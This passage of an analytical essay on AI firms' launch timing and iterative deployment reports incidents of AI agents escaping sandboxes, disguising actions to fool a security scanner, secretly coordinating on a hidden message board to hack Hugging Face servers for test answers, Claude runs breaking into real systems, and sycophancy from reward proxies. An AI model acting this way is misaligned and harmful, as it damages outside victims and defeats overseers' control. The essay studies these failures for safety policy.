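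These figures support Amodei's view that Anthropic lost the consumer market, but they leave out nearly all of Anthropic's revenue. At the rate in the table, the Claude app brought in about $70 million a year. Cohen and colleagues put the company's total revenue for 2025 at about $9 billion, more than a hundred times as much. Much of the rest seems to come from businesses, which buy access to Claude for their staff or build it into their own software. The figures also understate Google's reach, because people use Gemini inside Google's search engine and office software without opening the app.

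#### Comparing business revenue

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count them differently. Some customers buy Claude through partners such as Amazon and Google, which keep part of the price. Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only what is left after paying its partner, Microsoft. If a customer pays $100 and the partner's share is $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $80.

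In April 2026, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told employees that OpenAI considered Anthropic's revenue figures inflated, according to the Reuters report. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice because it is the main seller and its partners are only distributors. Both companies were preparing to go public, so each wanted investors to adopt its own measure. A headline saying that one had overtaken the other in revenue could depend on which method the writer used.

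OpenAI's huge audience hasn't yet made it profitable. Cohen and colleagues cite reports that the company lost about $5 billion in 2024 and expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026. They estimate that more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

#### Using more than one assistant

A later entrant loses less by waiting if people are willing to use several assistants. Cohen and colleagues conclude that new launches mostly enlarge the market and take few users from rivals. Total daily users rose after each of the 15 major launches they studied, by an average of 13.7 percent in 30 days. For example, ChatGPT also gained users when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

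That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Judging by the study's starting and ending figures, the market was growing by about 4 percent in an average month, so growth would have followed almost any date. Launches also come with publicity, and several happened so close together that the study counted some of the same growth more than once. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the launches caused the growth.

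Claude is also too small for a good test. Even if all 2.5 million of its daily users had left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 1 percent of its audience. Gemini is large enough, and its three launches in the study raised its market share by almost three percentage points in total. Some of the users it gained may have come from ChatGPT, and others may have been new to AI assistants.

The figures for daily use imply that the average monthly user opened ChatGPT on about 13 days in a month, Claude on six and Gemini on five. This could be because many people use ChatGPT as their main assistant and another for particular jobs, such as programming, or because some people use only Gemini, and only occasionally. Researchers would need to follow the same people across several apps to find out.

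People may be less willing to pay for several chatbots than to use several for free. Kahn predicted in 2024 that consumers wouldn't subscribe to more than one, and might want to use the same one at home as at work. If he was right, a latecomer can easily get people to try a free version but has to persuade them to cancel another subscription before they will pay.

### Why the later companies caught up

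Google's distribution is the simplest explanation for Gemini's growth. When Google launched the Gemini chatbot, it could reach 3.6 billion Android users, and it let those in the United States replace their phone's voice assistant with Gemini. By December 2025, 87 percent of Gemini's mobile users were on Android. Kahn thought chatbots had become so similar that distribution and price would decide the winner.

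But distribution can't explain sudden jumps in Gemini's popularity. Downloads rose by 373 percent when Google launched an image tool called Nano Banana in August 2025, although Android had been just as widespread the month before. People seem to have wanted the image tool. Distribution also didn't make Gemini a daily habit for its users, who visited infrequently.

Microsoft had excellent distribution through Windows and Office, but its Copilot app, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Grok together held about 9 percent of the mobile market. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI among programmers and businesses without a phone operating system or office software of its own. Distribution is therefore not enough to catch up, and it isn't always necessary, at least outside the consumer market.

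Computing power mattered to both Google and Anthropic. Google designs its own AI chips, which helps it control its costs. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by mid-2024, from investors including Amazon and Google, and needed funding on that scale to train its models. Mann said in 2025 that ten times as many chips would speed up his company's progress considerably, though not tenfold. But Microsoft and Meta could also afford vast computing power, so it doesn't explain why Google and Anthropic did better than those two companies.

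The two companies also had people who had helped invent the technology. Anthropic's founders included leaders of the team that trained GPT-3 at OpenAI, and soon after its founding, 14 OpenAI staff had joined. Google's researchers had invented the transformer. Both firms launched late but were already doing the research before ChatGPT came out, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. A company that started its research only after seeing ChatGPT would have been in a much weaker position.

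The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that a good model isn't enough to win over users. In January 2025 its model performed as well as OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost, but by December DeepSeek had only part of that shared 9 percent. Better models seem to matter more to people who use AI for work. The number of daily Claude users doubled after the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and revenue rose in proportion, so the new users were apparently as willing to pay as the old ones.

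Google and Anthropic probably built models as good as OpenAI's because they had skilled researchers and computing power. Distribution then helped Google reach consumers, while Anthropic did best with customers who could easily see that its product was better, such as programmers, who can check code by running it. There is little evidence that either company caught up because of what it learned by launching a few months after ChatGPT.

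### The limits of these histories

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had launched Claude in the summer of 2022. Anthropic might have become the leading consumer company, or ChatGPT might have overtaken it anyway. The race might have begun earlier, or an awkward early Claude might have persuaded other companies that the public wasn't interested. ChatGPT launched only once, so researchers can't make the kind of comparison that economists make when they study drug trials, across thousands of projects with and without a rival's failure.

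The companies in these histories are the ones that survived. Inflection, a start-up that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded, released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023, two months after Claude and Bard. Less than a year later, Suleyman and most of his staff left for Microsoft. Judging late launches by Google and Anthropic alone understates the business risk, just as early studies of market pioneers left out those that had failed.

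The executives all gave their accounts after ChatGPT's success had made it obvious that an unreleased chatbot had been valuable. Amodei sounded unsure in 2024, when he said of his decision, "I suspect it was the right thing to do". By the time of his 2026 interview, Anthropic was a few months from filing to sell shares, and a story of expensive restraint was good for its reputation. That doesn't make the story false, and Anthropic had already written in March 2023, long before it had stock market investors to impress, that it had kept Claude for research.

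The Reuters account of OpenAI's hurry has different weaknesses. Its four sources agree with each other, but they are anonymous and were describing events more than three years old. Claude was trained in "early 2022" according to Reuters, but in the summer according to Perrigo's article. Dated messages from November 2022 could show when Altman heard about Claude and what launch date OpenAI had in mind before then. Anthropic's internal plans could show whether it gave up a planned launch date or never intended to sell Claude that year.

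## Safety problems discovered only after release

Anthropic used the months before Claude's launch for safety research. OpenAI argues that developers also learn about safety by launching. Its policy of iterative deployment is to release successive systems and use what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the change of mind behind this policy. The company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, which a developer could practise for only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now gives this as its reason for holding back the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It has since come to expect a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last, so that a developer can learn from current systems how to make later ones safe.

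The argument needs four premises:

1. Testing before release misses important failures.
2. Real use reveals them.
3. Developers can correct them in time.
4. The lessons carry over to stronger systems.

If the third or fourth premise is false, a developer may expose people to a dangerous system and learn nothing it can use.

### What OpenAI didn't foresee

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its language model GPT-3, starting with a private trial. Its staff had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which someone secretly tries to sway public opinion. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company later caught hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

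As an early safeguard, OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because known influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and staff came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. Academic tests weren't much help either. Some used multiple-choice questions, for example, while customers were asking the model to write.

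This is decent evidence for the first two premises. It doesn't show that the original fears were wrong, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent influence operation is presumably harder to detect than medical spam.

Miles Brundage, the first-named author of the 2022 report, has since left OpenAI and objects to concluding from such cases that fears before a release are usually exaggerated. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he praised most of the company's later safety post but disputed its account of GPT-2. Brundage, who had been closely involved in that release, said none of the caution came from expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already. He worried that the post set up a burden of proof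 in which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them".

The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that GPT-2 looks harmless only in hindsight, and that the gradual release let OpenAI find out whether it was harmful while it could still turn the model off. Brundage's objection is strong because the first premise supports caution as much as release. If tests miss important failures, clean results are weaker evidence that a system is ready.

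Tests do catch some failures before release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after the company's own researchers raised concerns. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) adds that the company had to weigh the model's much greater ability to complete tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

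### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had each looked like an improvement. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery.

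OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour and ability | Generally good | No launch test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | The trial measured approval and usage, which flattery can raise |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the other two results |

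GPT-4o's sycophancy does not fully fit the premise that the problem was discovered only after release. OpenAI staff had been discussing it for a while, and the company was researching emotional reliance but had not turned that research into a test that could block a launch. Some testers did sense a problem. OpenAI relied on its good metrics over their impressions, and it now says that was the wrong choice.

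The case is also a problem for the second premise. The trial involved real use by customers, but its results were misleading because people who enjoy flattery are unlikely to report it as a fault. OpenAI found the problem within two days of the full release by monitoring early use, user feedback and its own internal signals. It had learned little from the trial because it was measuring the wrong outcome, much as European doctors learned little from using stents until somebody recorded the outcomes.

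The third premise is better supported. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The correction was nearly complete about four days after the update had reached everyone.

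OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. It also said it had underestimated how many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Restoring the old model didn't help anyone who had already acted on the new one's encouragement, and OpenAI didn't estimate how many people had done so.

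### Real use inside the company

A company can learn from real use without launching anything. OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of OpenAI staff used the model under monitoring.

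In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model, as part of a public contest. Staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site. It was working in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one, and posted the result.

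In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised its actions so the scanner wouldn't recognise them. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that approved or rejected single actions was not enough.

OpenAI stopped letting staff use the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasions. These are the company's own judgements, and a model doesn't always repeat its earlier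 behaviour in a replay.

All four premises of iterative deployment look fairly sound in this case, even though the public never used the model. The episode supports iterative deployment, as OpenAI says, but it weakens the case for releasing a model publicly in order to learn. thezvi distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment and argues that a company can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong.

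Staff can't find every fault before release. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. If a thousand employees each have ten conversations a day for a month, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least one of them will see it. If 500 million users have one conversation each in a week, it will appear about 500 times. Employees also differ from the public, so they may never discover how a chatbot affects a lonely teenager.

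### Seven weeks of warning signs

On 21 July 2026, the day after describing the long-running model, OpenAI disclosed a much worse failure. Its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability they were taking. The break-in is a hard case for the third premise because OpenAI had early warnings and working safeguards.

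According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service on 12 May, during training. Agents that were supposed to work separately then used the service to share discoveries, including ways to reach the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this in late May. On 5 July, a different group dealt with an outage caused by the agents. Its leaders didn't realize that the agents had been communicating, so they repaired the service and the tests resumed.

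By 8 July the agents had built a new message board. Over the next few days they got into dozens of Hugging Face servers and took passwords, other credentials and some private data. OpenAI's security system raised an alarm on 19 July, more than seven weeks after its staff first saw signs of trouble.

OpenAI already had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. The company estimates that the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI (2026) says it also deliberately left off the safeguards it had just described for the long-running model, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do.

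Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, had attacked the third premise a year earlier. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have brought them under control, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The break-in supports his point about timing, since the harm came before the correction. His objection was to rollouts, but OpenAI hadn't released the main model involved in the break-in and never meant to, so a company that postpones a launch to do more testing can still harm outsiders through the tests.

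OpenAI had partly anticipated Chaudhry's complaint. In its safety post, it concedes that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits, and suggests testing such models in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing only the tools the models develop. These precautions are sensible if the settings are secure, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had described as "highly isolated".

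### Faults that a company can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded. Published information can't be recalled either. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry that its long-running model had posted on GitHub, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, so a rival's model learned from an OpenAI failure before any rival's staff could have.

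That leak did no obvious harm. Stolen data and hacked computers are worse, because the victim has to assume someone may have kept a copy. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would be even worse, and updating the system later would not undo the harm. As in the economic models of reversible harm, the value of finding a problem through use depends on being able to act on the discovery.

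In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says it tests extensively before launch for the severe dangers it knows about, and relies on real use to reveal subtler problems, such as a change in tone. This approach is reasonable for problems like a chatbot's excessive praise, but it doesn't cover severe dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers have no tests for those, and the first real case may cause serious harm. The disagreement between defenders and critics of iterative deployment is mostly about how common such dangers will be in stronger systems.

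### Whether the lessons still apply to the next system

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts the fourth premise. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from earlier ones. thezvi thinks several such jumps have already happened, for example with GPT-4 and o1, the first reasoning model. The jumps that matter most would be those where existing safety methods stop working, and he thinks a model might well become more dangerous at the same time.

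The long-running model is a small example of what they fear. Earlier models stayed in their sandboxes partly because they gave up easily, so anyone who watched only those models could have concluded that the sandboxes were secure. That experience became misleading once OpenAI trained a more persistent model.

Releasing updates in small steps doesn't guarantee safety either. The GPT-4o update was close to Trager's favourable case, since OpenAI had been updating the same model frequently, but several minor changes still combined to cause a serious fault. The small step did give OpenAI a recent, familiar version to go back to.

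OpenAI's safety post calls insights from earlier models or training methods "useful but not definitive". The company has some evidence that lessons carry over. It found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use. However, that was mostly the same model, and carrying lessons over to a new, stronger one is harder.

Sometimes a lesson from one model applies to a later one and the company fails to use it. OpenAI knew from the long-running model that a persistent agent would look for ways around its limits. The Hugging Face agents did the same on a larger scale. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the break-in, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had no good way to stop, so they kept trying riskier methods.

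In both the flattery and the hacking, OpenAI rewarded a measurable stand-in for what it wanted (a thumbs-up in the first case, a passing grade in the second), and the model pursued the stand-in. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* blames the company's short-sightedness for a series of incidents, including the Hugging Face incident. Its case is partly speculation about what OpenAI's staff were thinking. Still, ignorance was not the main obstacle, since the company had known for a decade that models can learn to cheat for rewards and had invested heavily in preventing it.

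### Time for society to adapt

OpenAI also argues that, besides exposing faults, early release lets people experience AI's abilities as they improve, which society needs in order to understand and adapt to them. Schools that have already dealt with essay-writing chatbots, for example, may cope better with later AI systems. This reason does require a public launch, because schools learn nothing from a trial among OpenAI's staff.

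But a launch can also bring the next system closer. In thezvi's view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it started a race. It greatly increased AI use and spending, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped make OpenAI a product company. Google's "code red" fits that description. If a launch gives society a year's notice of what is coming but makes it come six months sooner, people have less time to prepare than the notice suggests. Nobody has measured either effect, so the adaptation argument remains plausible but untested. It is weakest for an ability that is dangerous from the first day, because people can do little to adapt before someone misuses it.

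### Whether competitors learned

If companies learn from one another's failures, other companies should show signs of having learned from the GPT-4o update. OpenAI published the symptoms, the likely cause and the gap in its tests within about a week, which is far more than most rivals reveal.

About a month later, Anthropic launched Claude 4 with a new standing instruction never to begin an answer by calling a question good, great or fascinating. The blogger dbreunig (2025) calls this "clearly inspired" by OpenAI's mistake, and reasons that Anthropic added an instruction because it had no time to retrain the model. He infers this from the timing and cites no statement from Anthropic. Another possible explanation is that Claude was flattering people in Anthropic's own tests. His own analysis shows that Anthropic uses such instructions as quick repairs for its model's bad habits, and Willison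 (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, likewise observes that they can often be read as a list of what the model used to do wrong. Both explanations could be true, and only Anthropic's internal records could show why it added the instruction.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. They tested for sycophancy, among other things (Techzine, *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, 2025), so both companies were measuring it by then. According to Tech Edition (2025), Anthropic found that sycophancy remained a problem in most of the models, but not in OpenAI's o3. The problem was evidently common, as one would expect if companies train their models in similar ways.

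A company can know about a rival's fault and measure it in its own product without having got rid of it. Sycophancy was still present in Claude a year after the GPT-4o update. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to figures Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic's definition includes fairly mild behaviour, such as giving way when a user disagrees, so these conversations weren't necessarily as bad as the ones OpenAI had apologised for. The figures also don't show whether Claude had improved since 2025.

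#### Anthropic's search of its own records

The best evidence that one AI company learned from another's failure comes from the Hugging Face break-in, because Anthropic acknowledged the connection at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began a review "in response to this incident". Anthropic started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet when it shouldn't have.

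By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Claude's instructions had said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and an outside testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data, and carried on after recognising that the company was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model also broke in, but stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real.

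These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so Anthropic could easily have missed them without knowing what to look for. OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown software flaw, while Claude had used access that was already open to it. Fixing OpenAI's flaw would therefore not have helped Anthropic, which found the incidents by checking whether its own models had ever got out. A follower can learn from a rival's failure even when the two companies' systems don't share the same defect.

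Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Sceptics question Anthropic's motive for publishing. SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* quotes Jake Moore of the security company ESET, who suggested that the publicity OpenAI had received made it easier for Anthropic to admit the same problem. Gergely Orosz, who writes a software newsletter, found it suspicious that Anthropic was only now sharing incidents from three months earlier. But if Anthropic's dates are right, it found the incidents only about a week before publishing them. Moore may be right. If so, OpenAI's disclosure made rivals more willing to be open, which is useful whatever their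 reasons.

In July, Anthropic learned mainly where to look for problems. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, both companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that evaluators would consider a problem. Some of the testing was meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some AI executives and safety researchers told Mills that they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour, because models find methods that people haven't thought of.

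How much rivals can learn depends on what the first company tells them. Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. The full report came out on 26 August. Anthropic was able to start its review from the announcement alone, but for five weeks OpenAI did not tell outsiders which of its monitors would have caught the agents, or that its staff had seen the warning signs in May.

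Anthropic was running similar tests on similar models, so it had records to search and people who knew how to search them. It wasn't holding back a product in order to learn any of this. A company that had stayed out of the field to watch would have read the same announcement but had no such records to check.

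## Delay, limited release and shared safety findings

A company can learn a good deal about a system without a full public launch by testing for longer, giving a few selected users access, or exchanging findings with rivals. But all of this takes time, and a competitor can launch in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both address this problem in their safety policies.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

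OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) not to deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust" the level of safeguards it requires.

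OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its own safeguards in response to a rival. It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use a rival's model instead. How much they achieve depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop an attacker 60 percent of the time, OpenAI's stop him 99 percent of the time, and he tries both. If the two attempts are independent, he succeeds about 41 percent of the time. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards so that they stopped him 80 percent of the time, he would succeed 52 percent of the time, a meaningful increase even though OpenAI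 would still be the more careful company. If the rival's safeguards stopped only 5 percent of attempts, the same change would raise his chances from 95 to 96 percent.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism. One objection is that it lets standards fall across the industry. Two companies with this rule could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, since each must stay safer than the other, but both could drop to just above the standards of the least careful developer. The rule is also hard to apply honestly, because outsiders can test which requests a rival's model refuses but can't see how well the rival monitors its users.

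Rivals can affect an OpenAI launch even if the company never invokes the provision, because its safety advisers also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

#### Anthropic's revision

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

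Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still contains some commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
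| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a close race against a careless competitor, when the pressure to rush is greatest. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The commitments to delay also don't apply to ordinary launches, since "highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

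The commitment to match careful competitors could help in the fear-of-missing-out case of Choi and colleagues' model, where each firm will wait if it trusts the other to wait. But competitors would have to prove they were being careful, and Anthropic concedes it often won't have enough information to tell whether they are.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

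Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For biological weapons, quick tests could no longer rule out a serious risk, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials ended. Some of the security that the old policy might have required was more than any single company could achieve alone. Anthropic did credit the policy with some success, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

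PC Gamer described the change as Anthropic ditching its defining safety promise. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen. In CSET's terms, the old promise was a costly signal because breaking it would have embarrassed the company, whereas a promise to consider pausing is almost impossible to break. But the old promise was voluntary and Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, so competitors could never rely on it completely.

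#### Delays in 2026

Both companies have since delayed work despite the competition. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. This made the delay a greater burden, since OpenAI could not use the model as freely inside the company while it waited. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level.

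OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable model that month, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, says the pause followed a series of safety incidents. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by six weeks and said no incident had prompted the delay. Both companies disclosed these delays while arguing for industry-wide limits, so each had a reason to emphasise its restraint.

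Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. A competitor that skips such monitoring can spend the money on a better model.

Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and hoped others would follow. But an agreement among competitors could conflict with antitrust law, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

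The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, or tokens, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total error of 30 units. If the first divides the sentence into 12 tokens, its error per token is 2.5. If the second divides it into 15, its error per token is 2, so it looks more capable. Measuring error per character would fix this problem, but Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

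### Releasing to a few users first

A limited release lets a company learn from real users while keeping the system away from most people. OpenAI tried a related approach, staged release, with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so the company published the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full version in November.

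Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers. In surveys by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The stages gave OpenAI time to collect such evidence, but it could not take back a version once people had downloaded it.

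Other researchers also limited how long OpenAI could usefully wait. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. They spent about $50,000 on computing to make it. After that, anyone who wanted a model of that size could get one without OpenAI.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview more selectively. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted general access and let selected software defenders use the model through Project Glasswing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI had run its own programme for trusted security users since February and expanded it soon after Anthropic's announcement.

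#### What selected users can't show

Selected users are good at revealing what a system can do. Mozilla's engineers, for example, can tell a real flaw from a false alarm and report it privately. Anthropic can also end their access if something goes wrong.

With enough use, such a group can uncover rare faults. If 50 organisations each have 200 engineers who use a model 20 times a day for 90 days, they will use it 18 million times, and a one-in-a-million fault would appear about 18 times. But they will encounter only faults that arise in their kind of work, and because the company chose them for being trustworthy, their use won't show what criminals would try.

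Limited releases also can't show how well safeguards work for the general public. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful hacking tools and prepared a version for general use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. How often this happens depends on what the public asks for.

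A company waiting to learn from a rival's launch gains much less from a limited release than from a public one. The developer gets private records from real users, but competitors can't test the system freely or train their own models on its answers. They learn little beyond the fact that the capability exists.

### How long a head start should last

*The Oracle's Gambit* presents a mathematical model of how long a laboratory should let defenders use a new AI model before attackers can get it. The laboratory can release the AI model to everyone at once, give it to nobody, or take a middle option in which defenders get it immediately and attackers get it when it becomes public *W* weeks later.

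Defenders and attackers race over each software flaw. A defender has to find the flaw, write, test and release a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. An attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. An attacker can also study a released patch to work out what it fixes. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

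Landolt and colleagues' estimates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview imply the following average times for a single flaw, if we ignore the attacker's option to study the patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender releases a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

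If both sides get the better AI, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out first. In this model, defenders benefit from having better AI than attackers, and gain little when AI improves equally for both.

The laboratory weighs this benefit against the cost of holding back the public release. Its payoff is

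*D* − *cW*

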